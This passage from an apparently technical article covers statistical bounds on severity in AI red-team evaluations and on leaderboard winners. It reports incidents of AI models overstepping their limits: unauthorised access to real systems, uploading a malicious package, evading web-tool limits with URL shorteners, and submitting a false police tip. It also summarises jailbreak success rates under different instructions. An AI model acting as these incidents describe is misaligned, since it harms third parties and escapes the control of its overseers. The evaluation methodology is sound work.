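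Fresh labels on a few of the reported cases can reveal such problems. For example, an evaluator might have 30 reference cases and ask an expert to label a random 20 of the 200 reported ones. If the reference and reported cases are exchangeable and the judge was fixed in advance, about two of the 20 bounds should be too high on average, and six or more would be too high less than 4% of the time. Finding six or more is therefore a good reason to withhold the bounds.

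## Checking whether red-team cases meet the exchangeability condition

Fresh labels on the reported cases can reveal a problem only after the evaluator has built her bounds, but she can ensure exchangeability in advance. After the red-team exercise ends, she closes the pool so that nobody adds or removes cases. She then draws cases uniformly at random for the experts to label, which makes every possible set of, say, 300 cases equally likely to become the labelled sample.

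### Why a random draw from a finished pool is enough

The random draw of cases to label provides the randomness that the rank argument needs. For any two cases A and B in the closed pool, a draw that includes A but not B is exactly as likely as the draw that includes B instead, along with the same 299 others. JOMI's swaps rely only on this symmetry, so they require no assumption about how the cases arose.

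A closed pool is a fixed list, so how cases A and B got into it does not affect exchangeability. This holds even if an attacking model wrote B by improving on A, or if the search spent a week optimizing for high judge scores.

The experts can start labelling before the exercise ends. As each case arrives, the evaluator can select it for labelling with the same fixed probability, using a random number unrelated to its content. This works only if the labels don't influence later attacks. If the attackers see them, labelling one case instead of another could have led to a different pool.

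She also needs a label for every case she draws. If the experts skip the longest transcripts, the cases they label are no longer a random sample, and the judge may well make its largest errors on the skipped ones. Replacing skipped cases with easier ones still leaves a non-random sample and makes the problem harder to notice.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers only the pool the cases were drawn from, because a case outside that pool could not have been drawn. It does not extend to ordinary use of the model or to the next red-team exercise.

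This limit matters more when the pool contains near-duplicates. Suppose the 200 highest-scoring cases are all variants of five attacks. The 30 reference cases will mostly be variants of the same five, so they are good evidence of how the judge scores those attacks, and the bounds are valid for this pool. But they are closer to five cases than 30 as evidence about the judge's errors on new attacks.

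The same limit applies to samples of real use. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses of Claude conversations for teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team's run used about 250,000 conversations from a fixed window in April and May, none of them from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Even a uniform draw from that window would not support claims about those customers or about conversations in June.

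Cases outside the pool can be much worse than anything in it. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The system cards Anthropic publishes with each model release had described milder cases, such as Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for price-fixing in a business evaluation. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that building evaluations representative of deployment is still an open research problem. An interval for the worst case in those audits could have been valid without indicating that such incidents might happen.

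### Common ways to lose exchangeability

Reusing labels from an earlier exercise avoids new labeling, but if the attacks have changed since then, the judge's errors on the old cases no longer indicate how large its errors are on the new ones. Comparing the old and new judge scores often reveals large changes. If a classifier can tell old cases from new ones by their text, they are also not exchangeable, although the difference may not affect the judge.

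Checking only the judge scores can miss a serious change. In the normal model used earlier, severity and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose the new attacks produce outputs that are one point milder on average, but the judge now overrates them by one point on average. The distribution of judge scores doesn't change, but a 90% lower bound based on the best prediction from plentiful old labels will be too high for about 37% of the new cases. Expert labels on new cases would reveal the change.

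Labelling only the alarming cases causes a different problem if someone picks them by impression. If a colleague skims the transcripts and passes on to the experts only those that are more severe than their judge scores predict, then in the same normal model the nominal 90% bound will be too high for about 55% of the reported cases. Labelling only alarming cases does no harm if "alarming" means "above a certain judge score", the experts label a random sample of those cases, and the report covers only others above the same score.

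The size of the reference set can be a warning sign. If an evaluator labels 300 cases at random and reports on the top 200 of 2,000, she should find about 30 reference cases, so finding 80 means that someone favoured high-scoring cases when choosing which to label. The count won't reveal favouritism among cases with similar scores. If she wants extra labels near the top of the ranking, she can give those cases a higher but known chance of being labelled and correct for it with weights.

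Experts may also stop labelling once they find something shocking. If 10% of the cases in a large pool are severe and the experts label cases in random order until they reach a severe one, they will label ten cases on average, but the share of severe cases in their sample will average about 26%. The judge will then seem to overstate severity less than it really does, so lower bounds will tend to be too high. In a random order, the most severe of 300 labelled cases comes last only one time in 300, so a sample that ends with its worst case is suspicious. Fixing the number of labels in advance prevents this bias.

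If the attackers choose when to stop, a random draw from the finished pool still gives valid bounds, but that choice makes the pool's success rate too high on average.

Tuning the judge on the labelled sample makes its errors there smaller than they will be on other cases. Pasting a few labelled cases into the judge's prompt as examples has the same effect. A judge that had memorised all 300 labels would make no errors on them, so every lower bound would equal the judge score. The random-split check described earlier won't detect this problem, so the evaluator should set some labelled cases aside for tuning and calibrate on the rest.

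A developer may update the model halfway through the exercise. If the evaluator chooses cases to label from the whole pool, the bounds are valid for that pool, which mixes two models. They could still be badly wrong for the newer model, which is probably the one readers care about. If the experts labelled only cases from before the update, even the claim that the bounds are valid for the pool fails. If the evaluator records the model version with each case, she can compare the judge's errors on the two models or treat the newer model's cases as a separate pool. If the judge changed midway, she can rescore every case with one version of the judge.

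Random labelling also can't make up for a selection rule that the evaluator never wrote down or didn't follow, because the reference set depends on that rule. A colleague can test the stated rule by trying to reproduce the evaluator's list from it. If the rule is "the highest judge scores" but the list contains the cases ranked 3rd, 11th and 40th, the evaluator must have used other information.

Often that information is the expert's own opinion of the cases, which the selection rule is not allowed to use. Dated records show whether the expert had already read or labelled a case when someone chose to feature it.

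### How developers choose the examples they publish

Anthropic discloses some of what an outsider would need to check its automated audits. It has given the number of sessions in its main behavioural audit, and its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025) has an appendix covering the seed instructions, the auditor's and judge's prompts, and transcripts.

Anthropic's choice of featured examples is harder to reproduce. For case studies on agentic misalignment, where a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions, Anthropic searched broadly with Petri, reviewed the results by hand, and presented transcripts with "compelling evidence" of the behaviour. What counts as compelling depends on the reviewer, so JOMI can't produce intervals for these cases.

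Knowing the number of runs makes an example much easier to interpret. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported worrying behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag challenge, which asks a model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic examined one of those nine transcripts in depth and also covered the other eight. If the runs were independent, the exact 95% interval for the rate is about 10% to 36%.

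That rate applies to one challenge, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The evaluation also drew attention because something went wrong in it. The 43 runs exclude every evaluation where nothing went wrong, so the interval can't show how often such behaviour occurs across AISI's tests.

For the September assessment, Anthropic also reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

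Finding all four known incidents again is only mildly reassuring. A search that finds half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time if each detection were independent. Incidents that an earlier search found are also probably easier to find than average.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples in four categories. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases it had "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact. The examples show that these behaviours occur, but estimating their rate would require a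 count of all comparable runs and some idea of how many incidents monitoring misses.

A case can begin with a random draw and still be a selected example, as the sensitive form shows. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic featured the case because of what the model did on that webpage.

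Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the tip to July 18 and its discovery to September 28, more than ten weeks later. An account published in early September would have left it out. Anthropic has since built tooling that, according to Bot Mutiny, blocked all the described cases in Anthropic's tests. If those cases guided the design, the perfect score may not carry over to new cases, just as a judge's accuracy on the labels used to tune it may not carry over to new labels.

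Published examples can also make a system look better than it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

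A correction for the winner's curse would not help a reader of that public version. The correction assumes that the evaluator picked cases for their high scores, so it usually lowers the estimated severity of those cases. If a developer has held back some of the worst examples, lowering the estimates for the rest misleads readers further. These documents all concern Anthropic's models, and other developers' practice may be quite different.

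### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Public competitions build their pools from whatever entrants submit. Entrants who want a prize have good reason to copy attacks that work and leave out those that fail. The organisers can still close the pool and label a random sample of the entries, which gives valid bounds for other entries. But unless the organisers also log failed attempts, the success rate among entries mostly reflects what people chose to send in.

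The instructions given to red-teamers also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some told red-teamers only to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed payments and prize money. Some researchers published their instructions in full, others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

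Feffer and colleagues then used a simulation to test the effect of instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, including one from the company Gray Swan and one from AISI, and had a language model revise each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. The least detailed version named only a domain, such as physical harm, and the most detailed named a specific harm within it. For each set, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them by trial and error against each of five target models. A judge model scored the responses from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a success.

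About 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the least detailed instructions, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed. Differences are larger in some subsets. On the largest target model, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the domain, but 5.1% and 5.3% at the two more detailed levels. For psychological harm across all five targets, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%.

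Instructions that included examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The rate was 15.1% for instructions that defined harm and 18.7% for those that didn't. Both comparisons depend on only five original sets of instructions, so some other feature of those sets might explain the differences. The evidence on level of detail is stronger, because the researchers varied it within each set.

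The same patterns appeared when a frontier model wrote the attacks and when it was the target. But the statistical model, which included both the instructions and the target model, explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. A single automated judge also determined which attacks succeeded, so its errors could explain some of the differences.

These results give a reason not to carry labels over from one exercise to the next, even if the model, attacker and judge stay the same. Suppose that in both exercises the judge flags 90% of real successes and 5% of failures, as in the earlier example. If the reported success rate is 21.7% in the first exercise and 14.4% in the second, false alarms make up about 19% of flagged cases in the first and about 31% in the second. An evaluator who calibrated on the first exercise would therefore be too confident about flagged cases in the second.

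Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate is "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind it. That is fair for any claim that one model is safer than another, or that an exercise found few harms of a particular kind. It seems too strong for a report that presents a single transcript, because a reader can see what the model did.

### When one example is enough

A report needs no interval if it claims only that a transcript is genuine and harmful, and an expert has confirmed this. Many red teamers would say they want only this kind of existence proof. Anthropic likewise wanted its case studies to provide "concrete anchor points" for abstract threats, so that others could measure similar failures.

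A single transcript, alarming or reassuring, is weak evidence of what a model usually does. In one of the four incidents in the September assessment, an internal research model broke into other people's systems, realised they were real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from points within that transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Anthropic concluded that the original ending may have been luck.

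Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming traditionally gave qualitative information about a system's weaknesses, but that researchers now often use it to produce numbers and compare systems. An existence proof, which only shows that a failure can happen, needs no severity score. But once a report prints "9 out of 10" beside a transcript, readers will compare it with other scores, so the number needs either an expert's label or a valid bound.

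Evaluators can measure how often a failure happens by building a test around one example, but the choice of example still affects the result. Anthropic built a simulation of the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These were new runs, so luck in the original one did not inflate the 80%. But Anthropic chose the scenario because Mythos 5 had failed in it, and the other two models may have weaknesses in scenarios that nobody has built yet, so the comparison probably overstates how much safer they are than Mythos 5. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on other tests of the same behaviours.

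### What evaluators should disclose

An outsider can check a bound only if the evaluator publishes enough to rebuild it.

| What to disclose | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| The size of the pool, when it closed, and which cases the evaluator left out | Whether a featured case is the worst of 50 or of 50,000 |
| The attackers' instructions, the number of attempts allowed, the model versions, and why the exercise stopped | Whether the pool resembles the situation they care about |
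| How and when she drew the labelled sample, and how many labels are missing | Whether the labelled and reported cases are exchangeable |
| The judge's version and prompt, and any labels used to tune it | Whether the judge had already seen the answers |
| The labelling guideline, and what the experts knew about each case | What the label measures |
| The selection rule, when she fixed it, and the highest judge score left out | Whether the rule gives the published list, and which labelled cases belong in the reference set |
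| The judge scores and expert labels of the reference cases, and the coverage level | Whether the bound follows from the data |

Most of this fits in a file with one row per case, giving its judge score, any expert label, the model version and whether it appears in the report. The file doesn't need to include prompts or outputs, so it doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. If the report features the top K cases, anyone can use the file to recalculate the bounds. The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the pool before drawing the labelled sample, so that others can later check whether the pool was changed.

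If some of the evidence has to stay private, outside reviewers can still tell readers whether it matters. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Similarly, a reviewer of a red-team report could check the full pool and state whether the published selection rule picks the published cases.

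## Adjusting when the cases come from an adaptive search

Sometimes an evaluator can no longer have experts label a random sample of the finished pool. Suppose the experts labelled 300 cases from the first week of an exercise, when the attacker was sending a fixed mix of prompts. The attacker then spent a month using the results to search for worse cases, and the report has to feature those. The labels still give some information about the judge's errors, but the old and new cases aren't exchangeable. Most methods that try to use such labels weight some labelled cases more than others.

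### Weighting by likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution and the reported case is an independent draw from another. Each case with features x gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio,

w(x) = probability of x under the search / probability of x in the labelled source.

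In ordinary conformal prediction, the n nonconformity scores and the added infinity all count equally. Here labelled case i counts for a share

w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

of the total, where x is the reported case, and infinity counts for the reported case's own share. The cutoff is the smallest entry at which the running total of shares reaches 1 − α. The proof is the rank argument with unequal chances. If we know which n + 1 cases we have but not which one came from the search, each is the likely candidate in proportion to its weight.

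Suppose that three of the nine invented cases used earlier to explain split conformal prediction (D, H and I) are role-play attacks, and so is the reported case. If role-play attacks made up a third of the labelled source but two-thirds of the search, they have a weight of 2 and the other cases have a weight of 0.5.

| Case | Nonconformity score | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
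| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| F | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| G | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| H | 1.8 | 2 | 7.0 |
| I | 3.0 | 2 | 9.0 |
| Reported case | infinity | 2 | 11.0 |

For 80% coverage, the running total has to reach 8.8, which happens at case I. With a judge score of 6.0, the interval is 3.0 to 9.0, compared with 4.2 to 7.8 without weights.

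Suppose instead that the reported case used a rare method that was four times as common in the search as in the labelled source. Its weight is 4, so the total weight is 13 and the cutoff is where the running total reaches 10.4. The nine labelled cases have a combined weight of only 9, so the cutoff is infinite and the interval is the whole scale.

This happens whenever the reported case's own weight is more than a fraction α of the total. Weights average 1 over the labelled source, so with 300 labels and 90% coverage the threshold is a weight of about 33. A search can easily produce cases with larger weights. If training makes an attacker 5% more likely to write each of the 100 tokens in a prompt, the prompt's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 132.

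Uneven weights also make the labels less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 6 for the nine cases above. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives the same quantity from how much coverage varies between large labelled samples. If judge scores are normally distributed, 300 labels have an effective sample size of about 110 when the search raises the average score by one standard deviation, and between five and six when it raises the average by two.

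The method works as intended when the weights are right. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on measurements of aerofoil noise, using a test set they had skewed by a known formula. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the skewed test cases on average, and weighted ones covered 90.8%, although coverage varied more from trial to trial than it did without the skew.

### Whether red-teamers can know the weights

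The method also assumes that cases with the same features have the same distribution of expert labels in both sources. Whether this is true depends on what the evaluator counts as a feature.

If the features are the full prompt and output, the assumption is reasonable, because an expert who reads the same text under the same guideline should give it the same label, whoever wrote the attack. But the evaluator then needs the probability of a whole conversation under each source. If the target model hasn't changed, its replies cancel out of the ratio of these probabilities, which leaves the attacker's turns. She may be able to calculate the probability of those turns if the attacker is a model whose token probabilities she can see. If the attacker makes a private plan first, as Petri's auditor does, she would have to add up the probability of the same words over every plan that could have led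 to them. For human attackers, she has no token probabilities to use.

She can estimate the ratio instead, by training a classifier to tell the search's cases from the labelled source's. The classifier's odds are proportional to the weights, and the unknown constant cancels. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage is exact with the true ratio and approximate with one close to it. But if the classifier separates the two sources perfectly, the search is producing cases that the labelled source never would, and reweighting the old labels cannot correct for that.

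Using only the judge score as a feature makes the ratio easy to estimate, but it breaks the assumption about labels. A search that exploits the judge's mistakes produces cases that deserve lower labels than earlier cases with the same score. In the earlier example of milder attacks that the judge overrated, the distribution of judge scores stayed the same, so every weight would be 1 and the nominal 90% bound would still be too high for about 37% of the new cases. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports the same limitation for an attack that exploits social conformity in language models, where the weights are 1 and can't help because the inputs stay fixed.

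Intervals that use only the prompt as a feature may not keep their coverage when someone changes the target's settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight language models in 12 configurations that varied settings such as temperature and quantization (the numerical precision of the weights). Coverage measured by calibrating and testing in one configuration could substantially overstate the coverage in another, even with the same tasks and trained model.

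### When the search learned from the labelled cases

Tibshirani and colleagues' method requires the search to be independent of the labelled sample, so it does not cover an attacker who studied the first week's results. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, allow this dependence, which they call feedback covariate shift. Their example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose better ones. In this setting, the labelled cases are independent draws, they determine the distribution of the next case, and the relation between case and label stays fixed.

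To weight a labelled case, the evaluator now removes it from the attacker's training data, puts the reported case in its place with a proposed label, and retrains the attacker. She then divides the retrained attacker's probability of generating the removed case by that case's probability in the original source. She has to repeat this for every labelled case and every proposed label, so 300 labelled cases with whole-number severities from 0 to 10 require 3,300 retrained attackers. If the attacker learned only from judge scores, the proposed label makes no difference and 300 are enough.

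Protein designers can often calculate these probabilities because they wrote the algorithm that chooses the next protein. The relation between a protein and its measurement also stays fixed. A red team that runs its own attacking model on a fixed list of prompts would be in a similar position, but few searches are that simple. The method also requires that the order of the labelled cases doesn't affect the search, but many attackers base each attempt on the previous one.

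Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, remove this restriction too. Let f be the joint probability density of all n + 1 cases in a given order. The share of case i is then

(sum of f over all orders with case i last) / (sum of f over all orders).

With these shares, the weighted interval has the stated marginal coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. But ten cases can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and 21 cases in about 5 × 10¹⁹. The evaluator also has to know f, but conformal prediction is attractive largely because it normally doesn't require such knowledge.

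Prinster and colleagues make the calculation manageable for a search that starts from n independent cases and then chooses new ones one at a time, using everything seen so far. If the search does not depend on the order of its past data, the computation at step t grows as (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t). For 300 initial cases and five steps, this product is about 2.6 trillion. They suggest counting only the most recent few steps. Counting two reduces the product to about 93,000 but makes the weights only estimates.

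In their experiments on fluorescent proteins, a neural network chose ten proteins in sequence, starting with 32 cases for training and 32 for calibration. Counting three or four steps kept coverage at or above the target, while simpler methods fell below it. Some intervals were infinitely wide, which the researchers found they could avoid by limiting how aggressively the search moved away from its starting data. A red team could do the same, but it would give up some of its ability to find severe cases to get narrower intervals for them. The researchers also knew every proposal probability exactly, because they had set the formula themselves.

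### Bounding the lost coverage

Instead of correcting for the change, an evaluator can ask how much coverage it could have cost her. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let her choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each labelled case, as long as she does so without looking at the data. The reported case has a weight of 1. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the sequence of nonconformity scores and the same sequence after swapping case i with the reported case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Then

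lost coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most 2δᵢ − δᵢ², where δᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the two cases' nonconformity scores.

Suppose experts labelled 100 cases in each of three weeks, and these distances are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, with the latest week closest to the reported case. With equal weights, a 90% interval could lose up to 29 percentage points of coverage, leaving 61%. Setting the first two weeks' weights to 0 reduces the maximum loss to just under 10 points, so coverage is at least 80%.

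This approach depends only on the nonconformity scores, so a search that moves to new topics doesn't reduce coverage if the judge's errors stay the same. The evaluator doesn't need proposal probabilities, and the relation between case and label can change slightly. But she can't calculate the distances without expert labels for cases from the search. The bound also applies only to marginal coverage, so coverage could fall much more among the highest-scoring cases.

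Labelling cases from several kinds of attack offers another protection. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method by Yang and Jin that covers each labelled source and any mixture of them. The method could help if the search only changes how often it uses known attacks, but a newly invented attack may lie outside every mixture.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

An evaluator may have to decide whether to report each case as it arrives, when she already knows the labels of earlier cases. Her selection rule then often depends on what she has reported so far. In 2024, Bao and colleagues proposed a method for this setting called CAP. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) showed that CAP does not give the selection-conditional coverage that Bao and colleagues claimed.

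CAP includes an earlier case in the reference set if today's rule would select it and the rule from the day it arrived would have selected both it and today's case, or neither. Suppose an evaluator reports scores above 5, but raises the threshold to 7 on the day after a report. Monday's case scores 8, Tuesday's 5.5 and Wednesday's 6, so she reports Monday's and Wednesday's. Both earlier cases meet the two conditions for Wednesday's interval. But if the 6 had come on Monday and the 8 on Wednesday, Tuesday's case would fail the second condition, because Tuesday's rule rejects 5.5 and accepts 8. The reference set therefore depends on the order in which the cases arrive, so the rank argument no longer works.

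Sale and Ramdas's method, EXPRESS, requires every earlier rule to treat the two cases alike. In the example, it keeps Tuesday's case and drops Monday's. Coverage then holds even given the full history of decisions, but the reference set can become very small. In a simulation with 10 cases labelled beforehand and 20 arriving in sequence, CAP's intervals missed more than the intended 40% of the time. EXPRESS's intervals missed at the intended rate, but about 18% of them were infinite.

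They also give less wasteful versions. One compares decisions over only the last few arrivals. Another builds a second interval from the cases labelled before the stream began, divides the permitted error between the two intervals, and reports their overlap.

EXPRESS works only for selection rules based on past decisions and the current case's features. Zheng and Jin's permutation method allows any selection rule, and it produced infinite intervals less often in their experiments. Neither method can correct for an attacker who adapts.

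For streams that change, a common alternative is adaptive conformal inference, which widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a success. It needs no proposal probabilities and no fixed relation between case and label. If it updates only on reported cases, a result that Sale and Ramdas adapt from earlier work limits the gap between the actual share of misses and the target α. After N reports, with step size γ and starting level α₁, the gap is at most

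(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γN).

With the target and starting level both at 10% and a step size of 0.05, this limit is 95 percentage points after 20 reported cases and falls to five points only after 380. A long-run average like this is therefore of little use to someone reading one report on 20 cases.

Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online selective conformal inference* that coverage can be good on average but very poor at particular times. Their method limits the share of misses among selected cases for any sequence. It also brings the error rate at each selected time, given everything that came before, close to the target, but only if the data are regular, for example independent draws from one distribution. A search that keeps improving doesn't produce data like that. The method also needs a label after each decision.

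Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, address the case where labels are scarcer. For each case, their method either outputs a set of possible labels or requests the true label, never both. They tested it with a small classifier that sorted prompts from a safety dataset into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier, trained only on plain prompts, was 79% accurate on plain prompts and 59% accurate on adversarially rewritten ones.

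In one setting with a nominal level of 75%, the method covered the true label for 72% of the 6,404 rewritten prompts, with an average of three labels per set. For about 5% of the prompts, it output a request for the label instead of a set. These requests count as misses, so coverage among the sets it output was about 76%. The guaranteed average coverage for a stream of that length and the 64 thresholds used is only about 48%.

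The theory requires the stream to be fixed in advance, as it was here. An adaptive search can still meet this requirement if neither the prediction sets nor the requested labels influence later attacks. But the method picks cases at random for labeling, so under the same condition the labeled cases would be a random sample of the finished pool. An evaluator who reports after the search ends could use them with JOMI to get a guarantee for the selected cases.

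### Combining weights with top-K selection

Even correct weights restore only marginal coverage, which is averaged over all the cases the search produces. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) notes that coverage can still be poor for particular kinds of case. The highest-scoring cases are an obvious concern.

No published method appears to combine likelihood-ratio weights with intervals for the top K. The closest work produces lists of cases instead of intervals. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), also by Jin and Candès, extends conformal selection to weighted cases. According to *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025), weighted p-values lack a dependence property that the usual proofs require, and they tend to be conservative. In their simplest form, they also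 can't fall below the case's own share of the total weight. A case with a weight of 132 among 300 labels could not have a p-value below about 0.3, however severe it looked. *KMM-CP* (2026) combines weights with a kind of selection, but it keeps the cases that most resemble the labelled data, which an adaptive search is designed to move away from.

The two corrections can be combined when the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution, the unlabelled cases are independent draws from another, and the evaluator knows the density ratio between them. In Jin and Ren's proof, every case that the rule would have picked is equally likely to be the reported one. Here, each such case's probability is proportional to its weight, which is given by the density ratio, so a weighted quantile over the reference set should give selection-conditional coverage. The argument fails if the search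 built later cases from earlier ones, because replacing one case would change the probability of the cases that followed.

The larger obstacle is the size of the reference set. Suppose judge scores are normally distributed and the report features the top tenth of the search's cases. If the search hasn't raised the scores, 300 labels give about 30 reference cases. That number falls to about three if the search has raised scores by one standard deviation, and usually to zero if it has raised them by two. Weighting can't make up for missing reference cases. The evaluator would do better to pay for nine new labels on cases drawn at random from the search's highest-scoring ones, which is enough for a 90% bound on the rest of that group.

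## Correcting the scores of top-ranked models

The winner's curse also affects leaderboards, where luck usually accounts for part of the top model's score. But a conformal interval needs labelled units comparable with the reported one, and when the units are models, hardly any are available.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a leaderboard for AI agents that fix software bugs. All 173 entries had attempted the same 500 tasks. An entry's score is the share of these tasks that it solved, and its true score is the share it would solve over all tasks of that kind. Nobody has observed this average for any entry, so there is nothing to calibrate on.

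An evaluator could instead predict something measurable, such as the leader's score on 500 new tasks, and calibrate on other entries she had run on new tasks. For a 90% bound she would need at least nine such entries near the top of the ranking, and they would have to be exchangeable with the leader. That is hard to believe when three of the top seven entries run the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Running the leader itself on the new tasks would also take less work.

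The tasks are a more plausible random sample than the models, so the methods below treat the models as fixed and assess how the ranking might have changed with a different draw of tasks.

### Intervals that hold for every model at once

In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated how often an ordinary 90% interval contains the winning candidate's true value. It did so in 0.85% of datasets when all candidates were equal, 77.9% when they differed moderately and 88.8% when they differed a lot. A clear winner's interval needs little correction because that candidate would probably have won on any draw of the data.

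The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate α equally among the n models. Each model's interval is its score plus or minus z standard errors, where z is the 1 − α/(2n) quantile of the standard normal distribution. With 20 models, this makes 95% intervals about 54% wider. All 20 intervals then contain their models' true scores with probability at least 95%, so the top-ranked model's interval contains its true score with at least that probability, whichever model ranks first.

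This is still an average over all the models that might have won, so it doesn't guarantee coverage given that a particular model won. Neufeld and colleagues show the difference with an example in which one candidate's true value is four standard errors above all the others. They report how often 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 2,000 simulated datasets.

| Datasets | Bonferroni interval | Ordinary interval |
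|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The best candidate won | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another candidate won | 81.1% | 0% |

An inferior candidate can win only if its score is unusually high, so its interval tends to lie too high. Judging from the figures, this happened in about 9% of the datasets, too few to bring the overall coverage below 90%. But anyone who adopted the winner in those datasets would have chosen the wrong candidate and trusted an overly optimistic interval.

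Coverage averaged over possible winners is enough for a claim about how good top-ranked models tend to be. An evaluator who wants to say how good a particular winner is needs coverage conditional on that model having won.

### Conditioning on the win

One way to get that coverage is to work out how the winner's score behaves once we know that it won. If the runner-up scored l, the winner must have scored more than l. With independent normal errors, the winner's score then follows a normal curve with everything below l cut off. If its true score is μ and its standard error is σ, the chance of a score of at least y is

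[1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ)/σ)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

Suppose the top-ranked model solved 80% of 500 tasks, so the standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. The ordinary 95% interval is 76.5% to 83.5%, but the conditional interval also depends on the runner-up's score.

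| Runner-up's score | Conditional 95% interval for the leader |
|---|---|
| 72.0% | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 77.0% | 75.3% to 83.5% |
| 79.6% | 50.4% to 82.7% |

When the runner-up is far behind, the correction barely changes the interval. But when the top model leads by only two tasks, the corrected interval is too wide to be useful. A much weaker model would almost never come first, but if it did, its score would probably be only just above the runner-up's. A narrow win therefore doesn't rule out a very low true score. According to Neufeld and colleagues, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this kind have infinite width on average.

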